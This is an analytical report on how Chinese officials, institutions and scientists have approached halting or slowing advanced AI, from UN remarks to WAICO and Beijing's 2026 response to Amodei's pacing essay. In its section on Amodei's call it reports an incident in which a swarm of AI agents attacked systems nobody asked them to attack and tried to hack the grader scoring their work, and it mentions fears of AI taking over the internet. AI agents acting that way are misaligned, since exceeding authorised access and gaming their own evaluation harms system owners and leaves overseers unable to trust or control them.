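# Chinese government and scientist positions on halting advanced AI

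## What does halting advanced AI mean, and who speaks for China?

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have urged governments to stop or limit the development of the most capable artificial intelligence, because people might lose control of it or use it to cause mass death. Companies and laboratories in the United States and China build most of these systems, so a halt without China would probably not last. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In China, the subject has come up in speeches by Xi Jinping, diplomatic proposals, companies' voluntary promises and open letters signed by professors. These statements are hard to compare because the speakers mean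 different things by stopping, and few of them can bind the state.

### Prohibitions, triggers and red lines

A prohibition is a ban in force from the start, which governments lift only when stated conditions hold. The best-known example is the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched in October 2025 (Bloomberg, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The signatories want nobody to build superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,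 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His distinction is reasonable, but the demand would still amount to a ban for any developer who cannot meet the conditions.

Under a capability trigger, or tripwire, development may continue until a model shows a named ability, at which point the developer or the state must stop, delay or test. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave the example of a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to prevent users from extracting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model. If it could not do both, it should not release the model, or even store it. Karnofsky thought the idea could attract people who disagree about how soon danger will come, since those who expect no danger would expect to do little more than run tests.

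The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a run of that size would be illegal. Inspectors would enforce the limit by watching the chips, without needing to find out what a model could do. Under a trigger, a company could train a model of that size and then test it. If the model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, the company would withhold it until safeguards were ready; otherwise, the company could sell it.

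The two rules differ most when the tests are inconclusive, because a prohibition still prevents developers from building M, while a trigger without a buffer allows it. Karnofsky proposes adding a buffer, so that the obligation begins when tests suggest the ability is near. Not every policy has one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized a developer's policy because development would halt only after a model had passed the critical threshold, by which time a dangerous model might already exist undetected.

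A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never have or use. Chinese researchers often pair it with a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), models below the yellow line need only basic testing, and models above it need much stronger assurance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, put both lines into a risk framework in July 2025. Under this framework, crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's further development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A call for a red line can therefore mean a permanent ban or a trigger for further measures, depending on what has to happen when a model crosses it.

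A slowdown is milder than either because it deliberately reduces the pace of development without halting it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading American AI companies asked Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so.

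### Stopping training, release or use

A halt can also apply at different stages. Stopping training keeps a model from gaining its abilities. Stopping release leaves the model inside the company, where staff can still use it. Shutting down a running system takes it away from people who already depend on it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, similarly distinguish between training a model, running it and adjusting it after training. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter less than control over how people run it. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), people could keep running today's systems while governments restricted new training, but any catastrophically dangerous systems already built would need monitoring in use.

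Governments have already interfered with the release and use of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year to comply with American export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

The point of release matters more in China than elsewhere because many of its leading developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters. Anyone can then download and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that tests before an open release should trigger a response earlier than tests on a closed model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends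 that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds before deployment and keep the ability to have humans take over, roll back the model or shut it down. A developer that has published its weights cannot do any of this to copies held by other people.

### Three Chinese words

Anquan (安全) means both safety and security, and is the word used in "national security" and "cybersecurity". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) warns that Chinese officials had developed ideas of AI anquan well before the present international field of AI safety took shape. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require providers to carry out anquan assessments. These mainly concern politically sensitive content, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety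 Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. An English reader may instead take "safety assessment" to mean a test of whether a model could help someone make bioweapons.

Kekong (可控), "controllable", has an even looser meaning. In July 2026 Xi promised that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. None of these meanings requires the ability to switch off a superintelligence.

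Xi also used a narrower term, shikong (失控), "loss of control", in the same speech. Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk about AI specifically; in January he had raised it about future technologies in general. But Arcesati doubts that the leadership shares Western safety researchers' worry that an AI's goals might diverge from its makers'. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal a day before the speech suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power.

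Translation can add a commitment that the Chinese text lacks. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, circulated a proposal in Chinese and English, which Singer and colleagues reprint. In the English version, the network wants scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The Chinese version says only 进行预警 ("give early warning") and doesn't mention thresholds. This difference matters a lot to anyone looking for Chinese support for capability triggers.

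### Who can speak for the state

The Communist Party's central leadership sets the direction that ministries follow. The public learns its views from Xi's speeches, Party decisions and summaries of study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's body of 24 senior officials. A July 2024 Party decision included the goal of a supervision system for AI anquan but did not name the risks it should cover. The summary of an April 2025 Politburo session was slightly more specific, mentioning technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Officials often publish only summaries. Premier Li Qiang argued at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), held annually in Shanghai, that humans should always control AI, but officials did not publish his full remarks.

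The Foreign Ministry states China's position to other governments, and its language on control is firm but general. Fast Company (2025) reported that Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called it "essential to ensure that AI remains under human control". He spoke of preventing autonomous weapons in the same sentence, so the remark is weak evidence of a position on superintelligence.

Regulators set domestic obligations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator for online services, and it shares AI policy with the science and industry ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body. The CAC also guides TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, whose experts turn broad policy into technical guidance. Unlike regulations, the committee's recommendations don't bind companies unless a regulator makes them compulsory.

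The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is further from the centre of government. It tests models, drafts standards and advises officials, and it has gathered voluntary safety commitments from companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). In July 2025 its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's WAIC treated the remark as significant because of the institute's role, but it was still a speech by an adviser. The official status of the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the same conference, is also unclear, because the organisers issued it in the conference's name and Concordia AI could find no government body publicly assigned to carry it out.

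University scientists may have access to China's leaders, but they have no authority to speak for the government. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, said at WAIC three months later that AI in charge of its own training could escape human prediction and control. The briefing shows that leaders listen to Zheng, but it does not make the warning an official position. Long lists of contributors can also mislead readers about whom a report represents. The World Internet Conference report states that it represents no individual, institution or country, although experts from CAICT, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to or commented on it.

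The authority of a state media article depends on whose words it prints. People's Daily's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) is a news agency report of Xi's WAIC speech, so it carries Xi's authority. A signed opinion article in the same newspaper doesn't commit anyone to its position, but it shows what editors found acceptable and perhaps what some officials want others to think about.

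### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

CnAISDA is the body that foreigners most easily mistake for an arm of the government. After Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, Chinese experts began to want one of their own, and several publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA was launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, as a network that included several of the contenders. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and another research centre under the industry ministry.

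At its launch, the network listed ten experts and no director. Its public face has been Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its other leading figures are Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. All three work at Tsinghua, and the network uses the university's address and telephone number.

CnAISDA claimed government support from the beginning. The Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a notice from Xue's institute at Tsinghua, described the network as representing the Chinese side. An official confirmed the support only in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said at WAIC that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of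 the government". His statement shows that Beijing approves of the network, but not that the network can make promises on Beijing's behalf.

Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions, but also to advise the government. They found no sign that it has its own staff or budget, or that it would test models itself as the British institute does. They think its experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs the network mainly to have a place in global discussions. In a later AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same researchers called it more of an "engagement platform" than a system of supervision. The newsletter Geopolitechs took the network's loose structure as a sign that Beijing might not yet have decided on its approach. The two readings are compatible, and under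 either one a CnAISDA text is poor evidence of settled state policy.

Its activity since then fits the Carnegie account fairly well. At WAIC in July 2026, it brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed workshop. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) again presented it as "representing China" and added model-testing research and standards work to its tasks.

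### How far each source commits the state

The list below is ranked by authority. Xi's statements are the most authoritative but among the vaguest, and the clearest language about stopping a model comes from researchers near the bottom of the list.

| Rank | Source | How far it commits the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party decisions and Xi's speeches | Set the direction for every ministry, usually without detail |
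| 2 | Regulations from the Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Bind companies in China, within the scope of the text |
| 3 | Foreign Ministry statements and proposals | State the official position abroad; create no duties at home |
| 4 | TC260 guidance and plans issued at WAIC | Show official thinking; compulsory only if a regulator makes them so |
| 5 | CAICT, the AIIA and CnAISDA | Have official backing but cannot bind the government |
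| 6 | Individual scientists and signed commentary in state media | Commit only the people who sign |

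## What has the Chinese government proposed for controlling advanced AI?

Since 2023, Chinese officials have proposed ways to control AI at the United Nations, at summits abroad and at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. None of the published texts requires developers or governments to stop training or releasing a model. Several include the tests, warnings and emergency plans that a capability trigger would need, and one ambassador asked for a way to switch AI off.

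### The "stop button"

Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke for China when the UN Security Council discussed AI in July 2023. He wanted countries to test AI systems throughout their life cycle, so that humanity would have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation comes from the copy of his speech in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, titled *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). A stop button would let people halt a system but wouldn't oblige them to. Zhang did not say who would control the button, which moments would count as critical, or whether it would halt training runs as well as systems already in use.

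Zhang went further in the next sentence of the speech, saying that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Taken literally, this would keep companies from training some models at all, which is closer to a prohibition than anything in the later, more authoritative texts. But Zhang was asking companies for restraint, did not say how to decide which technologies were too risky, and called all five points of the speech "preliminary observations". Zhang also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions, which would leave the Chinese government to decide what was too risky in China.

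In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt, presents this and other official statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. MIRI quotes the remark about a stop button but omits the sentence about companies, which is better evidence for its case. It also omits Zhang's complaint that "a certain developed country" was forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. Chinese officials have repeated versions of that complaint in most of their later proposals, often alongside the passages on safety.

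### The 2023 Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme (Foreign Ministry, *Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China's UN mission sent it to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023* (United Nations, 2023). The Initiative carries more authority than Zhang's remarks because Xi launched it, but it does not include the stop button.

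The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains eleven proposals. The most relevant is for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with separate rules for different tiers and categories of AI. The Initiative also states that developers should make sure AI "always remains under human control". Governments could add a capability trigger to a tiered system by requiring companies to withhold any model in the top tier, but the Initiative does not include such a requirement or define the tiers.

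Other parts of the Initiative would make some kinds of halt hard for Beijing to accept. China wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and wants the technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which almost certainly refers to American restrictions on chip exports. Beijing could cite these passages against any limit that preserved an American lead. The passages would be less useful against a limit that applied to everyone, because the Initiative also demands "equal rules for all countries".

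The Initiative ends by supporting UN discussions about "an international institution to govern AI". Such an institution could one day run a system of triggers, but China proposed no powers for it. China wanted decisions made by consensus and a gradual approach that respects differences between countries' policies.

Two weeks later China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, at the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, offered closer cooperation on an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

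The declaration covers the dangers of advanced AI more directly than the Initiative does. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase describes the worry about an AI's goals that Arcesati doubts China's leaders share. China's agreement does little to settle that doubt, because it shows that Beijing could accept wording it had negotiated with others. The Initiative is a better guide to what Beijing would write for itself.

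The declaration adds nothing about halting AI development. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them, but does not require them to act on a bad result. The United States and Britain accepted the same text, so it would be unfair to read the omission as Chinese reluctance. In February 2026, China and the United States were among 86 countries that signed the AI Impact Summit declaration, which contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

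China has accepted one firm limit on how AI is used. MIRI notes that in November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This agreement does not restrict how capable a model may become.

### Ding Xuexiang's brake

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, warned about an AI race at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. Ding said that if countries fell into "disorderly competition" over AI, it would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. This wording comes from the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). MIRI, working from a video of the event, gives the phrase as "reckless competition". The official wording is milder, because governments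 could make a race orderly with common rules without slowing it down.

Ding also compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not dare to press the accelerator without knowing that the brake worked. The brake in this comparison is there to let the driver go fast, so the comparison does not endorse a halt. Ding said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition" and that AI governance could draw lessons from the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity, two fields in which governments have accepted binding restrictions. Ding asked for "strong and effective rules" but did not propose any.

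These remarks carry less weight because Ding made them in answer to a question. His prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), presents AI as a source of growth and as a widening gap between rich and poor countries, but does not warn about a race. The government later circulated the answer in its own summary, so it evidently did not want to disown it.

### The Action Plan's thirteen points

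China's most detailed international proposal is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released in July 2025. The Foreign Ministry posted the full text the same day, but named the conference and its accompanying high-level meeting as the publisher. The plan appeals to "all parties" and has no signatories or deadlines.

Most of the thirteen points are about spreading AI. The first four cover new research, its use in industry and building data centres and power supplies, and include "bold experimentation" and fewer barriers to technology. Point 4 includes building computing capacity faster, whereas the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict computing to enforce a halt. Points 6 and 7 deal with training data and energy use. Point 9 is about AI in public services, where governments should regularly check the safety of their systems.

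Point 10, on safety, calls on countries to assess risks in time, manage AI by category and tier, and build "a risk testing and evaluation system". It also calls on them to share information about threats, develop emergency responses, explore ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse, and spend more on research into making AI safe and understandable. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes the plan as a signal of strong support for joint testing and emergency protocols, but calls its practical effect uncertain.

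Information sharing and emergency response would both be useful in a crisis. If a company found that its model had helped someone break into a power grid, it could warn foreign governments, which could check other models for the same weakness. The plan does not specify who would have to report, to whom or how quickly. An emergency response might include withdrawing the model, but the plan does not mention this. Emergency measures also normally begin after something has gone wrong, whereas a capability trigger would have to take effect before then.

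Point 12 includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", under which one country would accept another's test results. This could be the most valuable measure in the plan for a trigger between China and the United States, because neither government would stop its own companies based on tests it didn't trust. But mutual recognition appears beside joint laboratories and training courses, in a point about helping developing countries build their AI industries. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of sparing those countries the cost of repeating tests, which would also make Chinese models easier to export.

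The plan's support for open source complicates any trigger, because developers cannot recall published weights. In point 5, China calls for cross-border open-source communities and lower thresholds for using the technology. It also wants technical safety guidelines and a "compliance system" for open-source projects, and it limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. A regulator could use that term to justify withholding a dangerous model's weights, but the plan does not define it, and "sensitive" could just as well refer to commercial or military secrets.

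The remaining points are about where countries should do this work. Under point 8, countries would agree on technical standards through existing international bodies, and under point 13, companies and researchers would keep talking across borders. Point 11 makes the UN "the main channel" and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI (Magliveras, 2026). A trigger with legal force would therefore need a separate treaty, which the plan does not propose.

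### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi opened WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. The speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), makes four observations. The first is about growth and open source, which Xi called a "rare, historic opportunity". The second is about safety, where Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, Xi added that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

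In the sentence after the one on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. His obvious target was Washington, which has justified its chip restrictions on security grounds. His objection does not necessarily apply to a limit that both countries negotiated, but it suggests that Beijing would resist one that the United States defined alone and then applied to China in the name of safety. MIRI's memo ends its quotation just before the sentence on national security, which makes Xi sound readier to accept outside limits than he does in the full passage.

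The idea of early warning predates 2026. Zhang had asked for "risk warning and response mechanisms" in 2023, and the Politburo had discussed similar measures in April 2025. Zhang had also wanted to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", but in 2026 Xi himself raised loss of control in public and specifically about AI, which was new. The Foreign Ministry's same-day summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), left out the phrase "loss of control" but kept the line on human control. Summaries always leave things out, but officials would probably have kept the phrase if they had regarded it as a change of policy.

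DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes other signs of movement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that leaders' speeches used to mention safety last, if at all. Xi gave it a prominent place at the World AI Conference, and had said more than usual about it at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant, but now they have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns. She leaves open whether action will follow, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

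Lu and Arcesati also both highlighted Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thinks "inherent" could refer to flaws in a model's design rather than harm people do with it. That would bring Xi somewhat closer to the Western worry about AI with goals of its own, but two words in a long speech are weak evidence of that.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects China to test models' capabilities more before release and to tighten the rules on what companies may publish. No other prediction comes as close to a capability trigger. Xi announced neither measure, and Schaefer also took his speech to mean that China was not yet ready to give up open source. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models, but she cannot tell whether officials fear dangerous AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. A restriction meant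 to protect know-how might keep foreigners from using a model while still letting its developer build a more powerful one.

The conference also issued a Chair's Statement, which has received less attention than the speech. It calls on countries to strengthen safeguards for "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, according to a summary in MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The Action Plan had no separate provision for these models, which a trigger would first have to single out. However, China's internet regulator also published an initiative on governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". That principle is less favorable to a trigger, which would be of little use if each country chose its own threshold.

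### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most tangible result of China's diplomacy is WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at WAIC in 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Foreign Ministry, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran and Viet Nam, signed on 30 and 31 July (Foreign Ministry, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37.

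TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States was not among them. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Most of the founding governments care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it, and a halt agreed within WAICO would not bind American companies.

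Judging by Magliveras's account of its main articles, the agreement gives the organization no power to restrict AI development. The organization's purposes are to make AI widely available, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks collectively. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning national rules and technical standards, and encouraging open source. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as common standards, compatible systems and open source. Neither account mentions inspections, licences for training runs or penalties. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a model built by an army.

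WAICO's role could grow later. A Council of all member states makes its decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, which might include one for testing models. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. But a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice, and WAICO might start very small because it needs only three ratifications to begin work.

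WAICO also departs from China's earlier position on the UN. In 2023 Beijing wanted discussions within the UN about an international institution, and in 2025 it described the UN as the main channel. Caixin Global (2026) reported that WAICO is an independent organization outside the UN system. According to the state news agency Xinhua, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. Under its founding agreement, WAICO should also work towards "convergence" with the UN's own process. In practice, Beijing now has a second forum, which is based in Shanghai and does not include the United States.

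### What a trigger would still need

China's proposals include parts of a capability trigger, but these appear in different speeches and plans that vary widely in authority. The table lists each part that a working trigger would need, with the closest official proposal.

| Part of a trigger | Closest Chinese proposal | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named ability | Xi's "inherent and secondary risks" | Any list of abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen |
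| A test | Risk testing under point 10 of the Action Plan | An agreed method and a duty to test before release |
| Results that other countries trust | Mutual recognition under point 12 | Participating countries, and a clear link to frontier models |
| An early-warning threshold | Early warning, which both Zhang and Xi wanted | The level at which someone must give the warning |
| A duty to stop or delay | Zhang's "stop button"; emergency response under point 10 | Who must act, on what evidence and at which stage |
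| Outside checks | Information sharing and tracing under point 10 | Inspectors, or access to records of training runs |
| Conditions for resuming | None | An agreed standard of safety and someone to judge it |

If a Chinese company following the Action Plan found that its new model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, it would assess the risk, take some "targeted" measures and perhaps share what it had learned. The company could then publish the model's weights without China breaking any international promise, though domestic regulators might still act.

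Governments could close much of this gap without contradicting anything China has proposed. They could define the top tier of the Initiative's risk system by a few dangerous abilities, agree on the tests, and require companies to withhold any model that reached that tier. Inspection would be harder to add, because China insists on respect for national sovereignty in both the Initiative and the Action Plan. It has not offered in any of these texts to let foreigners check what its developers are training.

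## How has Beijing responded to calls to slow down or stop?

The clearest test of how Beijing responds to such calls came in September 2026, when the head of a leading American AI company called for a slowdown and several rivals agreed. Chinese officials and state media replied within two days, and Xi discussed AI with President Trump that month.

### Amodei's call

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, published the call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared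 that in six to twelve months a more capable one could take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so they could check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

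It was not yet clear what companies would have to slow. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that they still had to choose whether to base limits on models' capabilities, computing power, or how they divide resources between new and existing models (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). A limit based on capabilities would be close to a capability trigger.

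Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter. The American government did not back the call. Trump played it down the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan's Associated Press story *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

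The essay's passages on China are much less conciliatory than its third step. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard's critical commentary *The Race to What?*, 2026). Amodei therefore wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. He also wanted it to act against smugglers and stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his view that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

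The chip controls are central to the plan. If American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Scher and colleagues had put the lead at about six months in 2025. On those figures, the United States would have to hold China back further or persuade it to slow down too. The essay proposed trying both, which Chinese commentators saw as a contradiction.

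### What Guo Jiakun said

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answered a question about the essay at a regular press conference on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He also said that AI affected the well-being of all humanity, and that all parties should work together on its "open and inclusive development" for everyone's benefit.

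Several writers took this as a refusal. Rao's (2026) article in Semafor was headlined *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, and Scott Singer of Carnegie wrote that Beijing had "rejected the idea of slowing down". The Associated Press used a narrower headline, in which Beijing hit back at a call "to curb China's AI development".

Guo's words fit the narrower headline better. He did not mention slowing, pausing or limiting AI. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" describe the chip controls much better than a slowdown, which would presumably ease competition. "Fear-mongering" could refer either to the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger or to the claim that AI agents might soon take over the internet.

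The report by Xinhua, the state news agency, offers some evidence for the broader reading. It presents the remarks as a response to company heads who "called for slowing the technology's development" and does not mention chips. Readers who saw only that version would conclude that the ministry regarded the slowdown itself as fear-mongering. Guo also asked only for more development. It is fair to say that Beijing declined to support Amodei's call, but "rejected" is too strong because Guo did not announce such a decision.

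Stan attributes a harsher reply to the Commerce Ministry, which supposedly called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. This may be a mix-up, because Castillo and Chan report that the ministry made a similar complaint, about an American "monopoly of the AI industry", after American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models (training their own models on the output of stronger ones). The quotation is too uncertain to count as an official reply to the call for a slowdown.

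### "Cold War playbook"

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the People's Daily, used the strongest language. In a 13 September editorial, it said Amodei's essay looked like a statement about safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The editorial does not commit the government, but Guo's remark about confrontation the next day made the same complaint in milder terms.

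The paper then interviewed three specialists. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that companies gain from making AI sound dangerous. In his view, a company whose product might decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

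Xiao's and Liu's arguments are about motives, but a self-interested warning can still be correct. According to the Global Times, Liu also wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously. Amodei had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but the newspaper quoted him as saying only that China has "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The cut removed the comparison with other autocracies and made the remark read as praise.

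Xiang's objection is the most serious of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, put it as a question to Castillo and Chan: if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to advanced computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's plan didn't adequately address this objection, since Chinese companies would have to slow down while the export controls stayed in place, leaving them further behind than if they had refused.

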